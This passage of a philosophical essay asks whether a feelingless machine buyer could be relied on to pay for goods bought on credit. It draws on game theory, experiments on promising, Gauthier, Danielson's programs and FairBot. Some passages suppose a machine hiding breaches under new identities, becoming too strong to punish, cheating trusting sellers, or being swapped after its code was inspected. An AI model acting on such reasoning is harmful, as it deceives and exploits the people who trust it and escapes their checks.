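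He also has to keep refusing to deal. If he skipped only the next sale, the machine would save 60 and lose at most 40, so it would never pay. Skipping two sales is enough only if *d* is at least about 0.82.

Neither party needs any feelings for this. The machine pays to protect its future gains, and the seller stops dealing with a defaulter because he expects to lose money. But in some situations the machine loses its reason to pay.

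One is the last sale, when the machine has no future gains to protect. If both parties know in advance which sale will be the last, the seller will refuse to make it. The sale before it then effectively becomes the last, so the seller should refuse that one too, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about which sale will be the last prevents this, as long as another sale always remains likely enough. The original sale was already a last sale, because the seller was leaving the next day.

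The machine may also be able to hide a breach from other sellers. The seller it fails to pay will always know, but the machine could buy from a different seller each month, and sellers can only punish breaches they have heard of. If each breach has a chance *q* of becoming known, *d* must be at least 60/(60 + 40*q*). That is 0.75 when half of all breaches become known, and about 0.94 when one in ten does. If the machine can open an account under a new name, *q* is close to zero.

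Finally, the machine might become too strong to punish. The calculation assumes that it needs the seller's consent to get the goods. If it could take them by force or make them itself, it would lose nothing when he refused to deal. This was less of a problem for Hobbes, who thought that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. But Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist the humans they lived among, or to make those humans feel their resentment. He thought that humans should treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would strictly speaking owe them no justice. If a machine were powerful enough, humans would be the weak creatures, and a machine without feelings would lack the humanity that Hume relied on for gentle treatment.

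Even when self-interest leads the machine to pay, owing the money is not its reason for paying, since it would also pay 60 it did not owe if this kept the seller happy.

### Frank on the uses of guilt

Ederer and Stremitzer (2014), in *Promises and Expectations*, list the main reasons for keeping a promise as third-party enforcement, concern for one's reputation, and the promise's moral force. In a final transaction that no court can enforce, only the moral force remains. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that moral emotions give promises this force, and that people often benefit materially from having these emotions.

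Suppose a buyer would feel guilty about cheating, and the guilt would be as bad for him as losing an amount *G*. Cheating is then worth 100 − *G* to him and paying is worth 40, so he pays if *G* is at least 60. A seller who recognises this will sell to him, and he gains 40. A buyer known to feel nothing gets no goods and gains nothing, so being able to feel guilt makes a buyer better off even in money.

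The buyer does not pay for financial gain, since he already has the goods when payment is due. Verbeek mentions that Ulysses could have made a large bet with his companions that he would resist the Sirens, instead of having himself tied to the mast. Guilt works like a bet of this kind that the buyer cannot call off when he has to pay.

A buyer who looked capable of guilt but felt none would do better still, since he would get the full 100. Emotions can therefore solve the seller's problem only if they are hard to fake. Frank argues that they are, because people have little control over blushing, the pitch of their voice and some facial muscles. He and his colleagues had strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-off game for money, and found that the players could predict better than chance who would cheat them.

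Frank does not expect cheats to die out, however. Suppose a seller can pay 4 to find out for certain whether a buyer would cheat. Checking saves him 40 whenever the buyer would, so it is worthwhile only if more than one buyer in ten would cheat. When cheats are rarer than that, sellers stop checking and cheating becomes safe again.

Guilt also helps people who are impatient. Frank points out that we give too much weight to whatever is immediate. The money is available now, while the damage to our reputation comes later. Guilt begins at once, so it can counter the temptation. A machine with a steady discount factor of 0.9 would not need this help in the monthly sale, and might pay more regularly than a person who felt guilty. It would need a substitute for guilt mainly when it was dealing with someone for the last time or could hide a breach.

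The emotions of the other party matter too. In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants to steal a $200 briefcase. A day in court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so an owner who thinks only about money won't go, and the thief can take the briefcase safely. An owner known to get angry enough to go to court anyway is better protected, even if the thief has no feelings. Similarly, a seller known to pursue debtors at a loss would give the machine a reason to pay that didn't depend on the machine's feelings.

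Some computer scientists have concluded that machines need something like emotions. Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, propose building some of the functions of human emotions into artificial agents, partly to help them manage limited computing resources. These functions need not involve feeling, and a suitable disposition might serve the same function as guilt.

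### Promises in the laboratory

If Frank is right, people should often keep promises even when nobody can enforce them or find out about a breach. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in *Promises and Partnership* with a game that resembles a sale on credit. Player A can opt out, which gives both players $5. If A stays in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it comes up one. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. Each pair played only once.

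If B cares only about money, B will take the $14, so A should opt out. But when the players could not communicate, 44% of B players rolled the die. When B could first send A a written message, 67% rolled, and the share of pairs in which A stayed in and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which opting out paid $7. Across both versions, 79% of the B players who made a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have made one but did not.

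They explain this by guilt aversion. In their model, B feels guilty to the extent that A gets less than B thinks A expected. Suppose B believes that A puts the chance of a roll at *t*. A then expects 10*t* dollars, since a roll is worth $10 to A on average. If B takes the $14, B's guilt is 10*t* multiplied by a number that measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B rolls if this is more than the $4 gained by cheating. A promise makes B more likely to roll because it raises *t*. The players' guesses fit the model. When B could send messages, the B players who rolled guessed on average that A had put the chance of a roll at 73%, while those who did not roll guessed 45%.

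The wording of a message matters, but it is unclear how. In a later experiment, reported in *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise, and people behaved much as they did without any messages. But people also keep promises that do not contain the word "promise". *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of the €4 they had received, although breaking it had no foreseeable negative consequences. In a control group that simply chose whether to return any money, only 22% did. In the other experiment, 54% kept a promise to put a stamp on a postcard and mail it back anonymously within a week. When the experimenters left the word "promise" out of the commitment, the figure was 52%, as one would expect if Scanlon is right that the words themselves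 are not essential.

### Keeping one's word and not letting people down

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out two possible explanations of the 2006 results. Someone who has made a promise may want to avoid disappointing the other person, or may simply want to keep their word. A promise normally gives people both motives, so Vanberg designed an experiment to separate them.

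He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs, and most of them promised to roll the die if they got the chance. A computer then picked one member of each pair to decide whether to roll, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners did not know whether there had been a switch, so a partner who had received a promise expected as much either way. If deciders only want to avoid disappointing people, they should honour a stranger's promise as often as their own.

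Two later studies used the same method with students in Rome. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) returned to the original game, in which only B sends a message. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) kept Vanberg's game but changed the chance of a switch from 50% to either 25% or 75%. The table gives the share who rolled among deciders who had themselves promised someone that they would.

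| Experiment | Partner had the decider's own promise | New partner had someone else's promise | New partner had no promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2021 | 74% | 70% | 59% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, 25% chance of a switch | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, 75% chance of a switch | 58% | 28% | 27% |

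Vanberg's deciders kept their own promises but did not care about other people's. In the 2021 experiment, deciders honoured other people's promises almost as often as their own, which suggests that they were responding to what the partner expected. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa offer an explanation. Vanberg's players usually promised each other the same thing, so they had something like an informal agreement, and people may honour agreements for different reasons than one-sided promises. They acknowledge that cultural differences between the German and Italian students could also play a part. But culture cannot be the whole story, because the 2018 experiment produced both patterns in the same city. (Some of its groups were small. The 24% comes from only 21 decisions.)

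The 2021 data also show that promises don't account for all of the difference in behavior between people who make them and people who don't. Among deciders whose new partner had received no promise from anyone, 59% of those who had made a promise to their old partner rolled, compared with 39% of those who had not. This may be because trustworthy people are more likely to make promises.

Ederer and Stremitzer changed what the promisee expected without switching partners. Their 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which the promisor might turn out to be unable to perform. The promisee knew whether the promisor had a five in six or a one in six chance of being able to perform. Promisors who were able to perform gave an average of $7.08 out of a possible $12 when the chance had been high and $6.48 when it had been low, a small but statistically significant difference. Without a promise,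 there was no significant difference. Expectations seem to have mattered slightly, and only to people who had raised them by making a promise.

The 2018 experiment also tested this and found no such effect. Promisees expected less when a switch was likely, but promisors who kept their original partner rolled at least as often (58% of the time, compared with 51% when a switch was less likely). Motives may also differ between men and women. *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2024) found that men were more averse to guilt about disappointing others and that moral commitment drove more of women's choices.

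These two motives correspond to different philosophical accounts of promising. People who only want to avoid disappointing others have no reason to repay a lender who never expected the money back, just as Principle F does not bind a notoriously unreliable friend. Charness and Dufwenberg accept this implication and note that poker players need not feel guilty about bluffing, because nobody expects them to tell the truth. People who want to keep their word would repay the loan anyway, as Liberman thinks they should. A machine with the first motive would have to track what people expect of it, while one with the second would have to remember what it had said.

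Vanberg stresses that guilt could be behind both motives, since people might feel guilty about disappointing someone or about breaking their word. But he, like Charness and Dufwenberg, recorded people's choices and their guesses about others' expectations, not their feelings. In the guilt-aversion model, sensitivity to guilt is just a number that sets how much letting others down reduces an agent's utility. A machine's objective could include such a number without the machine feeling anything.

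### Players with psychopathic traits

Studying people who feel little guilt is a more direct way to test what guilt contributes. Most of the evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

James Rilling and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned volunteers' brains while they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those who scored higher on psychopathy, especially the men, defected more often. They were also less likely to keep cooperating once both players had started to. The researchers took the scans to suggest that low scorers were emotionally inclined to cooperate and had to overcome this to defect, and that the reverse was true of high scorers. Andreas Mokros and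 colleagues (2008), in *Diminished Cooperativeness of Psychopaths in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game Yields Higher Rewards*, found that psychopathic offenders cooperated less than healthy volunteers and earned more.

In *The Strategy of Psychopathy*, Matthew Gervais and colleagues (2013) found a more selective pattern among people outside prisons and hospitals. Participants had a conversation and then played an unannounced, one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Those who scored higher on callousness and manipulativeness tended to defect against partners who had interrupted them a lot, and against partners they had found no sign of meeting again.

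This last result resembles the monthly sale, in which the machine pays as long as it expects to deal with the seller again. If callous people treat a stranger worse when they don't expect to see him again, the seller in the original sale has good reason to worry. Rilling's results fit self-interested calculation less well. His players met the same partner repeatedly, yet some stopped cooperating even though cooperation was benefiting them. That may reflect poor planning rather than a lack of guilt.

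These studies are correlational, so they cannot show that a lack of guilt causes people to defect. They also tested cooperation rather than promise-keeping, and their subjects could still enjoy winning.

### Obligation or reliability

An agent that felt nothing and cared only about its payoffs would take the $14 every time in the 2006 experiments. Yet 44% of people rolled instead, even when they could not communicate and so had made no promise. The agent would therefore lack whatever makes people share with strangers, as well as guilt about broken promises.

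But people's feelings do not make them reliable enough for every seller. In the original sale, the seller needs more than a two-thirds chance of payment. The promisors of 2006 kept their promises 79% of the time and Vanberg's 73%, but the students at the cafeteria kept theirs only 63% of the time, and those in Rome in 2018 only 51% or 58%. They also had less to gain than the machine. Breaking a promise in the 2006 game raised a player's payoff from $10 to $14, while the machine can raise its payoff from 40 to 100. People can also often find excuses, and Grubiak (2025) suggests that an excuse can protect a promise-breaker's image and perhaps reduce guilt. Sellers who give credit to human strangers can usually rely on courts and credit records.

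The machine may still owe something despite its shortcoming. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, Michael gives the example of Agnes, who has committed to picking Sam up at the airport. She would still have to go even if she lost all interest in him.

The experiments are about motivation. About a fifth of the promisors in the 2006 experiment did not roll. Some of them may have felt no guilt, but that would not mean they had made no promise or were free to break it. The same is true of the machine, if it could make a promise at all. Without guilt, it is less likely to pay when it can get away with not paying, but it owes just as much, unless the debt depends on the seller's expecting payment, as it does under Principle F.

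The seller needs the machine to pay even when cheating would be profitable, and he needs some way to tell beforehand that it will. In people, guilt and its visible signs partly meet both needs. People who predict that AI systems will lack human honour may be right that they will feel no guilt, but a machine's inner workings might meet both needs without it, and a seller might be able to inspect those workings more closely than he can a human conscience.

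## Dispositions and readable programs as substitutes for feeling

A lasting disposition to pay, if sellers could detect it, would meet both needs. David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two kinds of self-interested agent. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves its aims from that moment on. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would serve its aims better. Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent that could choose its own disposition would become a constrained maximizer, because others would then be willing to cooperate with it.

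A constrained maximizer does not cooperate with partners it expects to cheat, and it keeps only agreements whose terms are roughly fair. For Gauthier, terms are fair when each side gives up about the same proportion of the most it could have gained. In the sale, any price between 40 and 100 benefits both parties, so each could gain at most 60, and the fair price is 70. At 60, the machine is getting a good deal and has no excuse for not paying. If the seller had held out for 95, the machine would gain only 5, and a constrained maximizer could take the goods and not pay. Ordinary morality is stricter, since it usually requires people to keep even hard bargains.

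### How well sellers must judge buyers

Suppose some buyers are keepers, who will pay when the time comes, and others are breakers, who won't. Sellers deal only with buyers they take to be keepers. They recognise a keeper with probability *p* and mistake a breaker for a keeper with probability *q*. A keeper gains 40 from a sale and a breaker gains 100, so their expected gains are 40*p* and 100*q*. Keeping is the better disposition when 40*p* exceeds 100*q*, that is, when *p* is more than 2.5 times *q*.

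If sellers accept 90% of keepers and 30% of breakers, keeping is worth 36 and breaking 30. If they accept 40% of breakers instead, breaking is worth 40 and becomes the better disposition. Breaking can be better even when sellers distinguish the two more reliably than chance. If they accept 60% of keepers and 40% of breakers, for example, breaking is worth 40 and keeping only 24. A lower price favours keeping because it leaves keepers with more. For keeping to be the better disposition at a price of 50, sellers must accept keepers at more than twice the rate of breakers, while at 80 they must accept them at more than five times the rate.

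To sell on credit, sellers need more than a two-thirds chance of payment. If a share *k* of all buyers are keepers, a buyer who looks like a keeper offers that chance only when *p*/*q* exceeds 2(1 − *k*)/*k*. The ratio must exceed 2 if half of all buyers are keepers, and 18 if one in ten is. So where keepers are rare, a test might be accurate enough to make honesty the better disposition but too inaccurate for anyone to sell on credit.

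### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier considered a more general case, in which either party can cheat the other. An agent gets 1 if it cheats a cooperator, *u*″ if both cooperate, *u*′ if neither does, and 0 if it cooperates and the other cheats. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, it misjudges the other and is cheated with probability *q*. In all other cases, neither cooperates and both get *u*′.

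A constrained maximizer can therefore expect

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′,

and a straightforward maximizer can expect

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The constrained maximizer does better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The fraction before the plus sign compares what a cheat gains with what cooperators gain. The fraction after it reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as they become rarer. (In the sale, no deal is worth 0 and an honest deal is worth 40% of a dishonest one. Putting in *u*′ = 0 and *u*″ = 0.4 gives 2.5 again.)

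With *u*″ = 2/3, *u*′ = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the threshold is 2 + 1 = 3. It rises to 11 if only one agent in ten is a constrained maximizer, and falls to about 2.1 if nine in ten are. A lone constrained maximizer among cheats can only lose, because it has nobody to cooperate with.

The argument therefore depends on how well agents can read each other. Gauthier thought that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance, but not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

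Another difficulty is that the calculation treats the share *r* as fixed, as if everyone else had already settled on a disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may work only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing at once, *r* depends on what they all choose. With the payoffs above and a *p*/*q* of 3, an agent should become constrained if it expects more than half of the others to be constrained, but not if it expects fewer than half. It cannot work out which to expect from self-interest alone. A company deciding how to build its machine is closer to the case Franssen allows, at least if the machine is too small a part of the market to change how everyone else behaves.

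### When payment falls due

Suppose the machine becomes a constrained maximizer, and the seller recognises this and hands over the goods. The disposition can bring the machine no further benefit in this sale, so why should the machine still act on it?

Gauthier answered that whether an act is rational depends on the disposition behind it. As Parfit (2001) explains the view, a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for the agent, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. On the standard view, an act is rational only if the act itself can be expected to be best for the agent.

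Parfit tested Gauthier's view with a story about two people on an island. One has a bomb and has made himself always carry out his threats, which lets him force the other to work for him. The victim's best escape is to become someone who always ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. But the man with the bomb does not notice the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If Gauthier is right, it is rational for the victim to refuse and die, because it was rational to acquire the disposition. Parfit thought it more plausible that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. He could likewise say that the machine may have been right to become a promise-keeper and yet be irrational to pay.

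A seller might not mind this objection, because he gets his 60 if the disposition holds, however the payment is classified. The objection matters to him if the machine can recognize its force and decide not to pay.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) suggests that the problem starts even earlier. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A reliable device will detect your intention at midnight, and you will be paid before it is time to drink. You may not hypnotise yourself or make side bets that would give you another reason to drink.

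Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you know you won't drink, and it seems impossible to intend to do something you know you won't do. Kavka concluded that to form an intention, you need reasons to do the thing intended as well as reasons to have the intention.

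The machine buyer is in a similar position. It would gain 40 by intending to pay, if the seller could detect the intention. But if it reasons in the standard way, it knows that it will have no reason to pay tomorrow, so it cannot form the intention today. It would then be unable to make a sincere promise, even though making one would be in its interest. Unlike drinking the toxin, which benefits nobody, paying would benefit the seller. That would give a considerate buyer a reason to pay, but this machine does not care about the seller.

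### Gauthier's second thoughts

Gauthier applied his principle to nuclear deterrence in 1984. Suppose a leader can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and retaliation would only add to the deaths. Forming the intention is rational if it is likely enough to prevent the attack. By Gauthier's principle, it would then also be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed, even for a leader who wanted above all to minimize deaths.

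Gauthier later rejected this conclusion. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* describes the theory Gauthier adopted instead in 1994. Under this theory, an agent should act on an intention only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never formed the intention. The machine passes this test because, after paying, it is still 40 ahead of where it would be without the sale. The toxin drinker also passes, since he gains a million dollars for a day's illness. The leader who retaliates fails because he would have been better off never making the threat.

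But the new test also excludes some useful promises. MacIntosh gives the example of a partner who will probably, but not certainly, cooperate first if you commit to cooperating second. If he lets you down, you have to cooperate anyway, and you end up worse off than if you had never committed. Gauthier accepted that his theory rules out commitments like this. Insurance appears to have the same structure. An insurer that pays for a burned-down house would have done better not to sell that policy, so an insurer that followed the 1994 theory in a one-off deal could not sincerely promise to pay.

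In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) had already found a problem that affects both theories. Gauthier recommends having whatever disposition best serves the agent's aims. That is the disposition to pay before the seller decides, but the disposition not to pay once he has handed over the goods. So an agent that keeps following Gauthier's advice will change its disposition just before payment falls due. The seller can foresee this, so he won't sell.

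Gauthier might reply that the machine should choose a disposition it will not revoke, because only that kind will persuade the seller. MacIntosh answers that if the machine really cannot revoke it, the disposition makes the machine pay but gives it no reason to. The machine would be like the cashier who cannot open the till. This is a good objection to Gauthier's claim that paying is *rational*. It is weak against the claim that a machine can solve the seller's problem without feelings, because the seller only needs to know that the machine cannot change its disposition before tomorrow.

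Gauthier later stopped describing cooperation as a constraint on maximizing. In a 2013 essay, he argued that rational agents who interact should look for an outcome that is efficient and fair to all of them, and do their part to bring it about.

### Sticking to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because he adopted it. A sophisticated chooser, in McClennen's terms, predicts how he will act when tempted and adopts only plans he expects to carry out, even if another plan would be better. Ulysses was a sophisticated chooser when he had his crew tie him to the mast, but he could have done without the rope if he had been resolute.

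In the sale, a sophisticated machine might pay an escrow agent, say, 5 to hold its money until the goods arrive, and so gain 35. A resolute machine would save the fee and gain 40. McClennen thought this advantage made resolute choice rational. On this view, the machine should compare whole plans. It could never have carried out a plan to take the goods and keep the money, because a seller who foresaw this would not have sold, and the machine would have gained nothing.

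Critics answer that the excluded plan becomes available tomorrow, when the machine will have the goods and can gain another 60 by dropping the plan it adopted. An agent that always drops its plans does worse over its life, but this is again a reason to *be* resolute, and the question was why a resolute agent should carry out this particular plan.

People can find this sort of resolve hard to maintain because temptation makes them reconsider. A machine might not repeat the calculation. If it were built to reconsider a plan only when it learned something unexpected, such as that the painting was a forgery, it would never notice that it could gain 60 by not paying. Whether this would make it rational is debatable, but people who reconsider every commitment are not obviously more rational than people who don't.

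### Changing what the machine wants

MacIntosh's own solution is for agents to change their aims. He keeps the standard view of rational action but points out that the machine's present aims give it a reason to acquire different ones. If it came to rank keeping its promise above having an extra 60, the seller would sell, and the machine would be better off even by its old standards. When payment came due, paying would best serve its new aims.

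The machine could subtract more than 60 from the value of any outcome in which it breaks its promise. The value of having both the goods and the money would then fall from 100 to below 40, so the machine would prefer to pay. Guilt does the same thing in Frank's theory, but the machine does not have to feel anything.

The new aims are also stable. After the seller has handed over the goods, going back to the old aims would lead the machine to break its promise, which it now wants to avoid. MacIntosh thus deals with the problem that defeated Gauthier's dispositions. The new aims concern only promises to agents who might respond to the machine's commitment, so the machine can go back on a promise if it discovers that the other party was never open to influence.

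MacIntosh argues that forbidding people to start caring about something because caring benefits them leads to contradictory advice, though starting to care for that reason may seem like bad faith. Suppose it would be greatly to your advantage to have someone brainwash you into wanting to keep a promise. A theory on which you should do whatever serves your aims implies that you should arrange this. If the theory also rules out acquiring intentions that conflict with your present aims, it implies that you should not.

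The proposal is more realistic for machines than for people, who can rarely decide what to care about. A developer can retrain a model to give weight to its commitments, and a simple program's aims may be a line of code that someone can edit. But easily changed aims are also a drawback for the seller. Although MacIntosh shows that the machine would not want to change its aims back, its owner might want to do so in order to keep the 60.

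This proposal comes closest to ordinary honesty. An honest person cares about keeping his word, rather than constantly wishing he could cheat and relying on a policy to stop himself.

### Danielson's tournaments

Gauthier argued with formulas, whereas Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, wrote his agents as computer programs and had them play each other in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He sided with Gauthier and McClennen against the standard theory of rational choice, and set out to show that moral agents could do better than amoral agents by the latter's own standards.

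Philipps (1994) reports in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Danielson thought cooperation in repeated games proves little about morality, because the players are only protecting their future gains, as the machine does in the monthly sale. So his programs met only once. He wrote them in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and they could recognise each other's strategies before they moved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program could contain lines that let other programs read and execute it.

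The conditional cooperator, a program based on Gauthier's constrained maximizer, cooperates with any program that will cooperate with it. Danielson questioned this because some programs cooperate with everyone, even programs that cheat them, so cooperating with them in return gains nothing. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with programs that would otherwise defect, and takes advantage of those that would cooperate regardless.

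The table shows what four kinds of program score against each other. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Program | Against unconditional cooperator | Against unconditional defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
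| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both programs that constrain themselves beat the defector, and the reciprocal cooperator does best. The totals depend on which programs take part. Without the unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators would tie. If unconditional cooperators outnumbered those two kinds combined, the defector would beat the conditional cooperator but not the reciprocal one.

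These programs, which presumably felt no guilt or anything else, show that an agent can follow Gauthier's strategy and profit from it without feelings. They do not show that a self-interested agent would adopt the strategy without help, because Danielson wrote the programs and made them readable. The programs also made no promises; each worked out what the other would do and made its move.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a moral monster. In the sale, it would pay a seller who had checked its program but not one who trusted everybody. Danielson defended it, arguing that kindness to unconditional cooperators indirectly helps the cheats who live off them. Philipps borrows an example from Gauthier and compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks that replacing the rabbits with careless people and the foxes with swindlers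 makes it obvious that morality is not just a matter of rational strategy.

Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is always the more rational of the two. It resembles a merchant who charges a reasonable price only to customers who haggle, and haggling takes time. Department stores did very well by charging everyone the same fixed prices, including customers who could have been talked into paying more.

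The ability to commit oneself can also be used to make threats. Danielson's robots also played Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. Philipps points out that a credible promise wins cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in Chicken it takes a credible threat. The players who do best in Chicken give way only to opponents who won't. A machine that can bind itself to pay 60 may also be able to bind itself to do something terrible unless someone pays it.

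### Programs that wait for each other

A program that reads the other player's program may still be unable to choose a move. If one program's rule is to do whatever the other does, and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. If two programs each copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their rules don't determine which. If each tries to find out by running the other, they may run forever without making a move. The conditional cooperator has this problem when it meets a copy of itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson wrote approximations of both his main programs that cooperate with their copies, but the constrained maximizer still cannot play against every possible program.

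One remedy is to arrange strategies in levels. At the bottom, a player just cooperates or defects. A player one level up has a rule that responds to the other's move, and a player two levels up responds to the other's rule. Philipps calculates that there are 4 possible rules on the first level above the bottom, 16 on the next and 65,536 on the one after that. A player can predict an opponent on a lower level, but two players on the same level may get stuck. For example, two reciprocal cooperators could each wait for the other to commit, because each would exploit an opponent that cooperated regardless. Philipps suggests that players with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what to do.

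These problems don't arise in a sale on credit. The seller reads the machine's program and sees what it will do after he hands over the goods. The machine only has to respond to what he has done, so neither side has to predict what the other will predict. The loops arise when both sides have to decide at once, each on the basis of the other's decision.

### FairBot

In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and several colleagues described a program, FairBot, that avoids the loop. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than running that program. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

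FairBot defects against a program that always defects, since there is no proof that such a program cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that neither could find such a proof. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

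Let X be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If X is provable, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so X is true. The proof system can derive this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem can look like a trick, but its proof is short. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself.

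1. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X is true". Formal systems that can do arithmetic can express sentences like this.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and by putting this together with S it can prove X. So if S is provable, X is provable.
3. We are given that if X is provable, X is true. So if S is provable, X is true.
4. Step 3 is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S.
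5. S is therefore provable, and by step 3, X is true.

The system can go through all of these steps itself, so it proves X.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only truths. It also does not need the other program to be an exact copy. Two FairBots written by different people in different programming languages will still cooperate, because the proof concerns what the programs do, not how their code is written. An older idea was to cooperate only with programs whose code is identical to one's own, but then a single extra space in the code would prevent cooperation.

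FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, as Gauthier would want. PrudentBot, described by the same researchers, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits the unconditional cooperator. The dispute between Gauthier and Danielson thus reappears among programs that can read each other's code and don't have to guess at each other's character.

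The guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Each program has to see the other's complete code, and that code must be what actually runs, but owners can swap programs after an inspection. The original result also allows an unlimited search for proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited resources, provided that the limits are generous enough. Even so, FairBot suits short programs whose behaviour can be proved from their code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody knows how to prove in advance what such a model will do in a sale.

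For programs that do satisfy the assumptions, a proof of what they will do gives better assurance than guilt does. A seller who has a proof that the machine will pay doesn't need it to promise, so this kind of assurance doesn't involve trust, and arguably doesn't involve promising either.

### Whether this is obligation

Paying because one has the right disposition is different from paying because one owes the money. When Gauthier's machine pays, its own aims fully explain why. The seller's loss is relevant only because the seller would not have dealt with a machine that was going to cause it. If the machine fails to pay, its failure is something like a bad investment, since a more reliable sort of machine would have earned more. But people don't resent others for making bad investments. The seller's complaint is that the machine wronged him, whether or not it would have done better overall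 by being the sort of machine that keeps its promises.

On Scanlon's account, the debt rests on what the seller could reasonably object to. Gauthier can reproduce some features of a directed obligation. The seller can cancel the agreement because it was made with him, and a constrained maximizer will not pay a passer-by instead. But Gauthier cannot use this to explain why the seller's claim should count for anything once the machine no longer benefits from being the kind of agent that respects it.

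The formulas also make the machine's honesty depend on whom it is dealing with. Suppose an experienced dealer recognises 90% of keepers and mistakes 10% of breakers for keepers. Keeping is then worth 36 to the machine and breaking is worth 10. A trusting newcomer also recognises 90% of keepers but mistakes 80% of breakers for keepers, so keeping is still worth 36 but breaking is worth 80. If the machine can tell the two apart, its best disposition is to keep its promises to the dealer and break them to the newcomer, even though it says the same words to both. By Gauthier's reasoning, it has no reason to keep its promises to the person who most needs it to, and a machine that became a better liar would be bound by fewer of its promises.

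People with nothing to offer are worse off still. The machine keeps agreements because it benefits from them, so it has no reason to make one with somebody who can give it nothing in return, or to spare him if it gains more by harming him. Gauthier says that agents may not improve their own position before bargaining by making others worse off, but this limit applies only between agents who want to cooperate. If this is all there is to morality, the machine owes nothing to anyone who can neither detect its disposition nor make cooperation benefit it.

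One of Gauthier's replies is that the restraint he describes is real. A buyer who pays because he fears the police or wants to buy again next month is simply maximizing. A constrained maximizer does much of what people want from a promisor, because it pays a seller it will never meet again, after the goods have changed hands, when nobody can make it pay.

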